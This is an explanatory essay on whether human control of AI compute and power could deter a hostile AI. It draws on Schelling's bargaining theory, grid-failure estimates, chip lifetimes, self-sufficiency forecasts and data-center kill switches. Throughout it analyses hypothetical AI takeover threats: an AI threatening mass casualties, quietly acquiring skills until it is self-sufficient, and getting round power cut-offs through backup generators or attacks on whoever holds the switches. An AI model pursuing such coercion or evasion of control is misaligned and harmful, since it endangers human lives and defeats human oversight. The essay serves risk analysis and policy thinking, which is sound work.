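# Can human control of computing and electricity offset an AI's threats?

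## What does it mean to hold an AI's computers and power hostage?

Advanced AI systems run in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that need electricity, cooling, repairs and replacement parts. People provide all of these, or operate the machines that do. Some researchers fear that a future AI could turn against human interests, gain the ability to kill very large numbers of people, and use that threat to achieve its goals. The people under threat would include those who keep the AI's own machines running.

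Control of an AI's computers and power gives people some counter-leverage, though it is hard to say how much. Counter-leverage is the ability to impose a loss on whoever is threatening you. The AI's dependence on people might deter it from attacking, secure people a tolerable bargain, or only delay the AI's demands until it can manage without human help. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terms, most of which are decades older than modern AI.

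### Threats, hostages and final offers

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated most conflicts as a form of bargaining. Each side's success depends on the other side's choices, and even bitter enemies usually share an interest in avoiding outcomes that ruin them both.

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a penalty for taking it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gave the example of a driver who parks across another car's path. The parked driver has nothing more to do, and the other driver decides whether to collide. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means forcing an action by threatening a penalty for failing to take it. For example, a landlord who wants a tenant out can turn off the water and electricity and wait. The two differ mainly in who has to make the first move. A deterrent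 threat can stand indefinitely, while a compellent threat needs a first step, a deadline, and some indication of how much compliance would be enough.

An AI that threatens mass death unless it gets control of chip factories is attempting compellence. People who reply that it would lose its power supply if it attacked are attempting deterrence, which is easier on Schelling's account. But these roles can reverse if the AI already controls what it wants and threatens harm only if people interfere. The AI then only has to stay put, while people who want it to withdraw have to act first. Schelling observed that making an opponent stop what he is already doing is much like compellence, so a good deal depends on how early people act.

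Either kind of threat also needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person a reason to stop only if stopping will keep them safe. If people intend to shut an AI down whatever it does, threatening to do so won't deter it, because it loses the same computers either way. An enemy who expects an attack regardless also has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* add that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, while a promise is a burden when it succeeds. If people threaten to cut an AI's power and the AI holds back, they lose little. If it goes ahead, they may face the attack and the blackout together.

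A hostage is something one side values that the other side can destroy or withhold. A security deposit is a mild example, since the landlord holds the tenant's money and the tenant takes care of the property to get it back. Hostages don't have to be locked up. Schelling described the nuclear balance of terror as an exchange of hostages because each superpower could kill the other's population, even though those people stayed at home thousands of miles away. The standoff with an AI is also mutual, since people control the data centers and the AI's weapons can reach the people.

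A house sale illustrates the two remaining terms, disagreement point and ultimatum. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept anything above $15,000. The disagreement point is what each side ends up with if bargaining fails. In this case, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money, and any price between the two figures is better for both. Now suppose the buyer can get an equally good house elsewhere for $16,000. The buyer will no longer pay more than that for the first house, so the range shrinks to between $15,000 and $16,000. The buyer can also give the seller an ultimatum, which is a demand to accept or suffer the consequences, made by a side that expects to lose little from a refusal. If the buyer offers $16,000, take it or leave it, and the seller refuses, the buyer loses nothing and the seller loses only the sale.

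For an AI, the equivalent of the second house would be self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to maintain and expand their physical base without human labor. An AI without it has a bad disagreement point and ought to be wary of final offers. This is only a tendency, because a bargainer can sometimes make a firm position credible without a good alternative. In Schelling's version of the sale, the buyer has no second house, but he makes a binding bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Going a dollar higher would cost him over $21,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him, so the seller has to believe that he won't.

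### Collapse of supply and deliberate cut-off

An AI could lose its computers and power in two ways. In a collapse of supply, it loses power, repairs or chips because the people who provide them are dead or disabled. In a deliberate cut-off, people disconnect, disable or destroy the facilities it runs on. Discussions of AI's dependence on humans often treat the two as the same, but they work very differently as leverage.

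If an AI kills the people who run the grid, the grid fails even if no human decides to retaliate. Schelling retold a film scene with the same logic. A pirate captain puts a knife to the throat of a captive who knows where the money is, and the captive keeps quiet. The mate laughs because a man with a cut throat can't tell them anything, and all three of them know it. An AI that threatens the people who run the grid has the same problem, because it needs them alive to keep its power on.

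*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an evolutionary analysis of AI populations that rely on people to restore them, finds the same limit in whole populations. A fully dependent AI population is constrained by the survival of the humans who sustain it, but a sufficiently autonomous one can keep expanding while humans decline.

The prospect of its computing and electricity supply collapsing deters an AI only from attacks large enough to cause that collapse. Most people are not essential to any particular data center, so an AI could threaten a region that has no data centers and makes no chips, or threaten to kill a million people while sparing the technicians. The supply would survive such an attack, perhaps badly disrupted, and the AI would have caused mass casualties without triggering the penalty.

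People can also cut off an AI deliberately in response to smaller attacks or threats alone, but this requires much more of them. They must be able to reach the right switches before the AI can stop them or find another source of computing or power. They must also be willing to act. Schelling reserved the word "threat" for a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes, and cutting off an AI that has promised to retaliate fits that description. Finally, they must agree among themselves. Schelling imagined a robber with a gun and six bullets holding up twenty men. The men can overpower him if they are willing to lose six, but their threat to rush him is empty if nobody will go first, and by threatening to shoot any two who talk, he can keep them from agreeing on who will.

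Collapse and a cut-off also differ in how well they survive a first strike. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack a second-strike capability, and Schelling held that a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Collapse meets this condition automatically, because the attack itself causes the penalty. A cut-off may not, because the AI could begin by attacking the people who control the switches.

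Despite these weaknesses, one advantage of a cut-off is that it can be selective. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* concludes that dependence alone does not favor AI behavior that benefits humans; people have to direct their help toward the systems that behave well. An operator can do this by shutting down one system and keeping another running, whereas a collapse would affect both.

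People may still be able to cut off an AI's computers and power after it stops needing their help. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) distinguishes how much an AI still needs human labor, chips and power from how much damage humans can do to it if bargaining fails. The model assumes that an AI grows more independent as it grows more capable. Once it no longer needs people, their only leverage is the damage they can do. For example, an AI with its own repair robots wouldn't need human electricians, but people could still disable one of its buildings.

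### A Cold War model for dependence

Several proposals for managing advanced AI borrow from nuclear strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a regime in which any state's aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI meets preventive sabotage by its rivals. Its model for how states deter each other is mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a country that launched a nuclear first strike could expect annihilation in return.

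A further proposal applies the same logic to the AI itself by keeping it unable to survive without humans, so that it has a reason not to destroy them. AI already depends on humans in a crude way, since the data centers and power grids would eventually stop if humanity vanished. Preserving that dependence deliberately would mean delaying the handover of critical infrastructure to AI systems and keeping control over where chips are made, where they go and what they do. It might also mean designing data centers that cannot operate without human intervention.

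According to the proposal, this arrangement could improve on nuclear mutual assured destruction, which required the victim to act. A government had to detect an attack, judge that it was real and decide to fire back, and the Cold War's close calls show how badly that could have gone. If an AI loses electricity and computing because the people who supply them are dead, nobody has to make that judgment, so there should be less room for miscalculation. Schelling gave a similar reason for surrendering control. Someone visibly carrying explosives that any assault would set off may deter attackers better than someone who must choose to detonate them.

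An AI that depends on people would lose its computers and power automatically if society collapsed. This seems to prevent one kind of error but not another. A false alarm can't trigger the loss, and the AI has no reason to doubt that people would go through with it. But the AI could still misjudge whether it can manage alone. If it overrates its robots or its stock of spare parts, it could attack in error, and human restraint could not then prevent the collapse. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, called the choice between automatic retaliation and deliberate control an acute dilemma. The AI's dependence on people does not resolve it. People who rely on collapse alone have chosen automatic retaliation, and they have no response to an AI that threatens something less than collapse.

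The Cold War record supports the same conclusion. The proposal acknowledges that nuclear deterrence may have encouraged risky behavior in smaller conflicts and that it gave both sides an incentive to build more dangerous arsenals. The AI equivalent of that risky behavior is a series of limited threats. Like the nuclear powers, an AI would also have an incentive to strengthen its position, in its case by taking back the computing and electricity it knows are held hostage.

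The proposal has no detailed plan and leaves its hardest questions open, including how an AI might get around the safeguards and how long they would work against a system that plans better than their designers. According to the proposal, a completely airtight system looks unrealistic because a rogue AI would need to control only enough infrastructure to ensure its own survival. It also includes the caveat that an AI, unlike a warhead, would have goals of its own. That difference may be the most serious, because nuclear deterrence never had to work against weapons that were trying to escape it.

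### Four conditions

Cutting off supplies has worked against an armed and defiant opponent before. By Schelling's account, French forces under de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy in June 1945, against Allied plans. They intended to annex it and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and this worked. The episode proves little about AI, because de Gaulle was an ally with no means of killing millions of Americans, but it does show the conditions that this kind of hostage has to meet.

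Threatening to cut off an AI's computing or electricity works only if the AI depends on that supply, the way the French army depended completely on American stores. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* states that only those who control a chokepoint, a supply the AI cannot get elsewhere, have leverage. A power company achieves little by disconnecting an AI that can keep running in another country.

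People have to be able to withhold the AI's computers and power. Truman needed only to send a notice. Nobody could use the notice to trigger a catastrophe, and he did not have to coordinate with rival suppliers.

An AI's computers and power can serve as a hostage only if the AI minds losing them. Schelling wrote that coercion requires a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose, and that a threat of pure damage will not work on an unmanned vehicle. Even between humans, it can be hard to verify that someone would mind a loss. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court as a hostage may be unable to convince the enemy that he is fond of her.

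Finally, the loss has to outweigh what the threat could gain. De Gaulle stood to gain what the French called a minor frontier adjustment and to lose his army's supplies. For an AI, the comparison also depends on how likely people are to give in, because the penalty follows only if the threat fails. Suppose a successful threat is worth 30 units to the AI, its supply is worth 100, and after a refusal it would carry out the threat and lose the supply. If people give in with probability p, the threat is worth making when 30p is greater than 100(1 − p), or when p is above roughly 77 percent. If the AI becomes independent enough that the supply is worth only 10 to it, the threshold falls to 25 percent.

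## What does an AI need from people, and how long could it last without them?

If everyone who supplies an AI stopped working tomorrow, most of the electricity would probably go out within a day. The chips could last for years wherever there was still power, but the factories that make new ones might take decades to restart. An AI planning an attack would have to replace each of these supplies before it ran out, so these timescales determine how much a collapse of supply would harm it.

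### Power and cooling

According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Some sites generate part of their own electricity, but data centers mostly depend on a public grid, which people staff around the clock.

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* is one of the few attempts to estimate how long a power grid would run without people. Una, a power engineer, wrote it for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. Coal plants would be among the first to fail. Workers have to push coal onto a conveyor with bulldozers, and the bunkers inside the plant hold between eight hours' supply and a little over a day's. An alarm that needs a response goes off every one to three hours on average. Una expected many coal plants to shut themselves down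 within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants need less attention, but their pipelines would probably hold pressure for only one to three days. A nuclear plant might run for a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric plant for days or weeks.

The grid as a whole would fail sooner than its sturdiest plants, because each plant that shuts down strains the others. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours, even with operators working to contain the damage. The operators kept an isolated "island" of nearly 6,000 megawatts running in western New York and later used it to restart the grid. Without operators, Una guessed, most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. This is one engineer's guess, made when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Today's grid would fail in a different order, but it would still need people to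 balance it.

Preparation would greatly change the estimate. Una thought that operators with enough warning could cut off whole districts, split the grid into islands and disable non-critical alarms. Coal plants had perhaps 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand and could make it last six months or more by running at lower output. Nuclear plants could run for about a year. An AI that planned an attack would have this kind of warning. It could try to cut off every customer except its own data centers, though it would still need something to drive the bulldozers and repair the lines.

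Backup generators can cover a power outage only until their fuel runs out. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators without priority delivery contracts may be unable to get more fuel after a catastrophe. Cooling usually stops when the power does, because its pumps and fans run on electricity, and chips shut down when they overheat.

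### Repairs, spare parts and chips

Large AI systems break down often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total with eight GPUs to a server. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every half hour.

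These figures make the hardware look more fragile than it is. Training links thousands of chips so tightly that one fault can stop the whole job, but often the job needs only a restart. It is unclear what share of faults a restart can fix. *Leto* (2026), which separates these faults from those that require a reset, repair or replacement, cites 22.7 percent for 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent for a study of 256 GPUs. An AI that only wanted to survive could also stop training and run separate copies of itself on whatever machines still worked.

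Other failures need a technician. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent at IBM, and many of those failures required a repair by the vendor. On the computing platform described in *SIGMA* (2025), software had taken over much of the recovery work, but the time to repair a failed machine still depended mainly on an outside company's servicing schedule.

Suppose that nobody repairs anything and every failure is permanent. If 2 percent of the machines fail each month, 78 percent are left after a year and 48 percent after three years. If 5 percent fail each month, 54 percent are left after a year and 16 percent after three. These assumptions are pessimistic, because some failures would clear with a restart and a robot could take working parts from failed machines.

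GPUs seem to fail much less often than the 9 percent a year that is commonly quoted. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that rate, from a study by Meta, alongside the view, common among investors who doubt AI chips as a long-term asset, that the chips last two or three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) explains why the 9 percent is misleading. Meta counted 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips and traced 220 of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. Those 220 scale up to about nine per hundred chips a year, but they were interruptions, and most memory errors clear without a new card. On a cluster called Delta, operators physically replaced 0.36 percent of A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of the newer H100s. The H100 figure is imprecise because it is based on only two cards, but it would have to be off by a factor of ten to match the 9 percent.

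Zeoli puts the physical life of a GPU at seven to nine years, and notes that cloud companies recently retired chips of that age for reasons other than failure. Goedecke collects similar evidence, including Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses a lower figure of five to seven years. All of these chips had steady power, cooling and technicians, so they are better evidence of how long the silicon can last than of how long an abandoned data center would keep running.

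Replacing the chips is the hardest part. AI Impacts describes a supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, scattered around the world, and much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Lee says he isn't an expert on the industry, but if he is roughly right, the existing chips would wear out first.

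| What the AI needs | How long it lasts once people stop working | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | About a day in most of the US and Canada; months for some plants with preparation | Una, an informal estimate |
| Backup power | Until the fuel on site runs out | Mulhall and colleagues on the risk to deliveries |
| Cooling | Usually as long as the power | Pumps and fans need electricity |
| Repairs | 54 to 78 percent of machines left after a year with no repairs | Illustration from the IBM rates in *ReviveMoE* |
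| Spare parts | Until local stock and salvage run out | Outside servicing is already the bottleneck in *SIGMA* |
| Existing chips | Five to nine years with power and cooling; two to three in the most pessimistic view | AI Impacts, Zeoli, Gulf News |
| Chip factories and mines | Production stops almost at once; restarting could take decades | Lee's guess in Cotra and Lee |

### How much of its workforce can a grid lose?

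A mass-casualty attack might leave most people alive, so it also matters how well a grid runs when only some of its workers are missing. The best evidence comes from pandemic planning.

For the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *The Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak* (2007), the US electricity industry identified 50,000 workers who were essential and very hard to replace, such as plant operators and transmission system operators. The industry expected the power supply to become seriously less stable if 40 percent of them were absent. It expected the same rate of absence among a second group of 75,000, including maintenance mechanics and engineers, to limit the supply but not stop it.

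A later assessment, the Department of Homeland Security's *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure* (2015), was more optimistic. It cites government modeling in which even the most severe pandemic was unlikely to disrupt the grid. Power suffered only when so many workers were absent that losing a single operator idled a plant. The department worried more about another emergency during the pandemic, such as a bad storm. Utilities borrow repair crews from each other after storms, and in a pandemic there might be none to borrow. Fuel supply was also vulnerable. About two thirds of US coal traveled at least partly by rail, and modeling suggested that a 14 percent absence rate could back up trains at some of the largest rail yards.

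Nuclear plants have firmer staffing limits. Farrar, Cihlář and colleagues (2020) report in *Continued safe operation of nuclear power generation plants during the Covid-19 pandemic* that the French operator EDF could run its plants for two weeks with up to 40 percent of staff missing, or for 12 weeks with 25 percent missing. NucNet's *Special teams can be mobilised if needed, says Paris-based nuclear society SFEN* gives two to three weeks with 40 percent missing. Regulators would force a plant to close if staffing fell below the safe minimum. Plants also need refueling every 12 to 24 months, which is difficult with a reduced workforce because it requires several hundred extra workers, some of them specialists from abroad.

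These thresholds all assume that the missing workers will come back. A plan that can handle a 40 percent absence for two weeks offers little help if 40 percent of the staff are dead, because training a replacement for a control room can take years. Surviving workers may also stay away. Rice yields in Liberia fell by 12 percent during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, which infected far fewer people than Covid-19 did, and Mulhall and colleagues attribute the drop largely to fear of infection. They also estimate that, without good planning, a power company could run out of control room staff within a few weeks, since one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. In 2020 the organization that oversees the North American grid warned of a workforce loss so severe that utilities could no longer serve normal demand safely, according to the E&E News article *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators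 brace for the worst*.

An AI that attacked people could therefore lose its electricity even if it killed far fewer than the planning thresholds suggest. It would also have trouble predicting the result. Fear might keep more workers at home than the attack killed, but demand for electricity would also fall, and a grid with spare capacity is easier to run. In France, consumption dropped to about 15 percent below normal in March 2020. This uncertainty probably makes a cautious AI more reluctant to attack a region where it has data centers, but it does much less to protect regions on a separate grid.

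Other industries besides electricity also have to keep going. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the United States would need between 14 and 45 million workers on site to maintain basic services such as food, water, power and communications during the first three months of an extreme pandemic. Their estimate leaves out most upstream suppliers, so the number needed to keep data centers running for years would presumably be higher.

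### Is killing everyone suicide for the AI?

In some accounts of AI catastrophe, everyone on Earth dies at nearly the same moment, without warning. AI Impacts argues that an AI that did this in something like today's economy would probably doom itself too, because it would have killed the people who run the power plants, make the chips and do the many other jobs its data centers need.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do those jobs itself, but points out that the AI couldn't be sure without trying. Even good robot hands wouldn't be enough, because most people have excellent hands and still have to learn each skill. If the AI killed everyone before practicing, its future would depend on abilities it had never tested.

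An AI could practice first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because an AI that makes its own chips or maintains its own grid is much easier to spot than one that is lying about its goals. This reply seems weaker than the first. Companies already want to automate chip factories and power plants to save money, so an AI could learn these skills openly, on jobs that people had given it. People would notice the practice but have no reason to think it was preparation for an attack.

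The AI could also force or persuade skilled workers to help it until it no longer needed them. According to AI Impacts, this is much harder than winning over a small group, because the relevant people are spread across many countries and would all have to cooperate. The difficulty depends on how many people the AI needs, which keeps changing with automation.

Another objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that the usual argument for why an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which would give it a reason to stay running. Without such goals, it would have less reason to seize power. But AI Impacts concedes that an AI might kill others and then itself, as some humans do.

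The argument is strongest against an attack by an AI that has made no preparations. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it leaves out the AI's perspective and so misses obvious partial solutions. An AI could attack without a working chip factory if it were reasonably confident of building one before its chips wore out. It would weigh the risk of failing to do so against the risk of waiting, since people might shut it down or build a rival in the meantime.

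### Could an AI live off what people left behind?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could fairly easily keep running without people until it could make its own chips. In his thought experiment, everyone dies at once, leaving a single AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and building more robots from scrap speeds up the work. Homes and data centers contain enormous numbers of chips, solar cells can last for 30 years, and robots can repair each other. The AI would still be a long way from making new chips, but Byrnes sees no reason it would have to hurry.

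One critic replied that the grid would collapse within days and the generators would break down within weeks or months. This is plausible, but it doesn't affect a chip that runs on its own solar panel, and the critic accepted that an AI running this way could rebuild, though slowly and painfully. People still disagree about how much computing a dangerous AI would need. Byrnes expects future systems to need about one chip for each human-level mind. If the AI needs a large data center to run, a few salvaged panels won't power it.

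Suppose each chip uses one kilowatt, including its cooling. The power available to Colossus 2 could then run more than 900,000 chips, while a thousand would need about one megawatt. Powering those thousand with solar would take an array rated at several megawatts and batteries for the night, a far smaller job than keeping a continental grid running. Using only a thousand would also leave the AI with plenty of spare chips.

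The evidence on chip lifetimes partly supports Byrnes. If operators replace fewer than one GPU in a hundred each year, a careful AI with a large stock and a small load could probably keep some running for a long time. Byrnes also cites reports of GPUs lasting for decades, but the data center record covers less than a decade. His argument also relies on robots that can do improvised electrical work outdoors. He notes that students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. Rewiring a rooftop solar system to work without the grid is harder, and nobody would be there to help if both robots broke.

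If Byrnes is right, an AI could survive the collapse of its supply but would lose most of its computing. A system that had run on hundreds of thousands of chips might have only a handful for years. That loss would still strongly deter an AI with some goals, but one that cared only about the distant future might consider it a tolerable delay.

### When could AI systems manage without people?

Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasting. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a completely self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and industry, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

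This is harder than surviving on salvage. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace the buildings, power plants and chips they run on. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same machines. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power plants. In the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against dangers like geomagnetic storms.

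By this definition, self-sufficiency also depends on what people have built. An AI might be clever enough to run a power plant through robots, but it isn't self-sufficient if the robots don't exist and people still do the work. Cotra thinks that once AI systems can do every job in their own production, the companies involved will race to automate and will finish within a couple of years.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is about 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They disagree more about how quickly the physical world will change than about how clever AI will become.

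The first dispute is about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind human ones. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned that robots might compensate with other kinds of sensors, much as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

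On the software side, Cotra points to an advance by Google DeepMind in general-purpose robotics, shown in videos of robots handling slight disturbances in their surroundings. She expects this technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and would push back her forecast for the robot path if it stagnated. She thinks AI will learn physical tasks much as it learned language tasks, when developers trained it on a very broad range of text and it picked up coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

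Coping with a slight disturbance is much easier than maintaining a power plant alone. Lee mainly worries that a humanoid robot may need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A video of a short task can't show how long a robot will last. He would take a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

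Reliability also determines how many working robots mass production can provide. If production started at Cotra's rough figure of 10,000 humanoid robots a year and doubled annually, and none wore out, the total would pass 10 million after about ten years and 100 million after about 14. But if each robot lasted only a week, keeping 10 million at work would take 520 million new ones a year. Lee agrees that production becomes fairly predictable once companies have a design that works, but he doubts that they have one yet. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots.

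Lee bases this partly on machines he has covered as a journalist. When he first wrote about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread.

Profits may be less of an obstacle in chipmaking. Cotra points out that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so there is a lot of money in automating whatever limits its output. Lee wonders whether routine labor is the limit. He expects that factories have already automated most of it, leaving people to fix unusual problems using knowledge that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies could train AI on those tasks because it would be profitable, or that AI could become a good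 enough learner to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

An AI could learn chipmaking by trial and error much more easily while people are still around, because in a working economy it could order parts and make mistakes. After a collapse, it would have to learn before its existing chips wore out. So even if Cotra is right about how fast AI learns, an early attack would be risky, and an AI confident that it would eventually learn the work would have a reason to wait.

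They also disagree about how many people an AI would need just before it became self-sufficient. Cotra asked whether an AI population might get by with a thousand unskilled workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Lee thinks AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but that it would need far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions. Even if machines did 99 percent of every job, people would still have to do the rest in places such as a particular mine in Chile, telephone poles and crawl spaces, which are too spread out for a small group to cover.

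Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number falls. Neither of them has a careful count. The fall could matter well before the number reaches zero, because an AI that needs tens of millions of workers depends on a functioning society, while one that needs a few thousand might be able to coerce or recruit them.

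## Could people cut off the supply, and what would it cost them?

An AI that needed only a few thousand workers might threaten or recruit them, and the prospect of a collapse would then do little to restrain it. People would have to cut off its supply deliberately. Shutting down a single data center is fairly easy, since its staff can turn off the machines or the utility can disconnect the power. Shutting down an AI that runs in many places is much harder, and broader cut-offs do more harm to the people who impose them.

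| Option | What it could reach | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting one site | The computers at that site | Any other services that run there |
| Regional power cut | Data centers in the region, once their backup power runs out | Electricity for homes, businesses and water systems |
| Physical strikes | Known sites within range | The buildings and chips, and possibly lives |
| Internet shutdown | Communication between copies of the AI, but not the computers they run on | Much of banking, communications and public services |
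| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Power grids and poorly shielded electronics over large areas | The same grids and electronics, with a risk of nuclear war |

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) analyzed the last two options and a more speculative one, the use of other AI tools against the rogue system. He chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thinks both are probably critical parts of an overall strategy.

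### Disconnecting data centers from the grid

When a grid runs short of electricity, its operators can cut off some customers to stop the whole system from failing. The industry calls this firm load shed. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing large new customers, including data centers, during firm load shed. Any equipment this requires must be in place before the customer connects. The rule applies to customers that connect to the high-voltage transmission network after December 31, 2025, except for critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the result as a so-called kill switch, which lets the state's grid operator disconnect data centers remotely.

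The nickname suggests a broader power than the act provides. The curtailment rule applies only during firm load shed, when the grid is short of electricity, so it wouldn't help against a dangerous AI on a grid with plenty. It also doesn't apply to data centers that connected before 2026. But the equipment would work just as well in another kind of emergency if someone had the authority to order its use.

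Utility Dive reports that the mandatory rule covers loads of 75 megawatts or more. The act uses the same figure in other provisions, including one for a voluntary program in which large customers compete to be paid for cutting their demand. These customers get at least 24 hours' notice, which may be enough for a forecast heat wave but would also give an AI at least a day to prepare.

Backup generators weaken a power cut further. Another part of the act covers large customers whose backup generators can supply at least half of their on-site demand. Once the grid operator has used almost all of its other market tools, it can have the utility order such a customer either to start its generators or to reduce its load. Both choices relieve the grid equally well, but a data center that starts its generators can keep computing for an AI.

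To shut down such a site, people would have to stop the generators as well, or block their fuel deliveries. This is still manageable for one building whose owner cooperates, but it is harder if the owner objects or if dozens of sites have large fuel tanks.

Some data centers sit beside a power plant and draw electricity directly from it. In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas ruled on a case in which the computing company Crusoe had two loads at the same connection point as a wind project. The companies wanted a proportional limit on how much power use they would have to cut. According to the law firm White & Case, the grid operator warned that companies could pair large computing loads with nominal generation and keep most of their demand outside its control. The commission sided with the operator and, Utility Dive reports, concluded that curtailing one load while the other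 stayed online would undermine the purpose of the curtailment rule, which is to make the plant's electricity available to the grid in an emergency.

That dispute shows that data center owners have ordinary commercial reasons to make their power harder to cut off, though neither side was thinking about a hostile AI. An AI that wanted the same protection might therefore get it without asking.

Disconnecting many sites at once could also endanger everyone else's electricity. Data centers already drop off the grid automatically when the voltage dips, to protect their equipment. Utility Dive cites a warning from Kenteel Engineering that if several hundred or several thousand megawatts of computing do this together, the grid suddenly loses a large amount of demand. A deliberate cut of the same size would have the same effect, and generators would briefly produce far more power than customers were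 using. Colossus 2 alone has nearly a thousand megawatts of computing. Operators would probably want to disconnect sites that large in stages and turn down power plants to match, which would give the AI time to react.

People could black out a whole region without knowing which building the AI is in, but most residents would lose power before the AI did. Most homes have no backup power, while data centers usually do, and it might keep them running for hours or perhaps days. A regional blackout is therefore a poor substitute for switches at individual sites.

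Neither kind of power cut would necessarily stop a whole AI system. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers. Disconnecting one data center reduces the computing available to the model, but the copies elsewhere keep running.

### Attacking the buildings

Armed forces have already knocked large data centers offline. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged buildings and disrupted power at three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. Amazon said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* adds that two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Availability zones are groups of data centers kept separate so that a failure in one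 leaves the others running. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud providers.

A month later, Iran used a threat against a data center as leverage. On April 3, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a video with satellite imagery of Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi. Tarre's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026) quotes him as promising retaliation if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens 'complete and utter annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* also links the threat to Iran's power supply.

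This was a deterrent threat in Schelling's sense, since Iran had to act only if the United States did. The March strikes had made it believable. It is unclear whether the threat deterred anyone. The OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026), an entry in the organization's AI incident monitor, recorded no attack on the campus by April 6, and a ceasefire had begun by April 9. Small Wars Journal argued that data centers remained potential targets even then.

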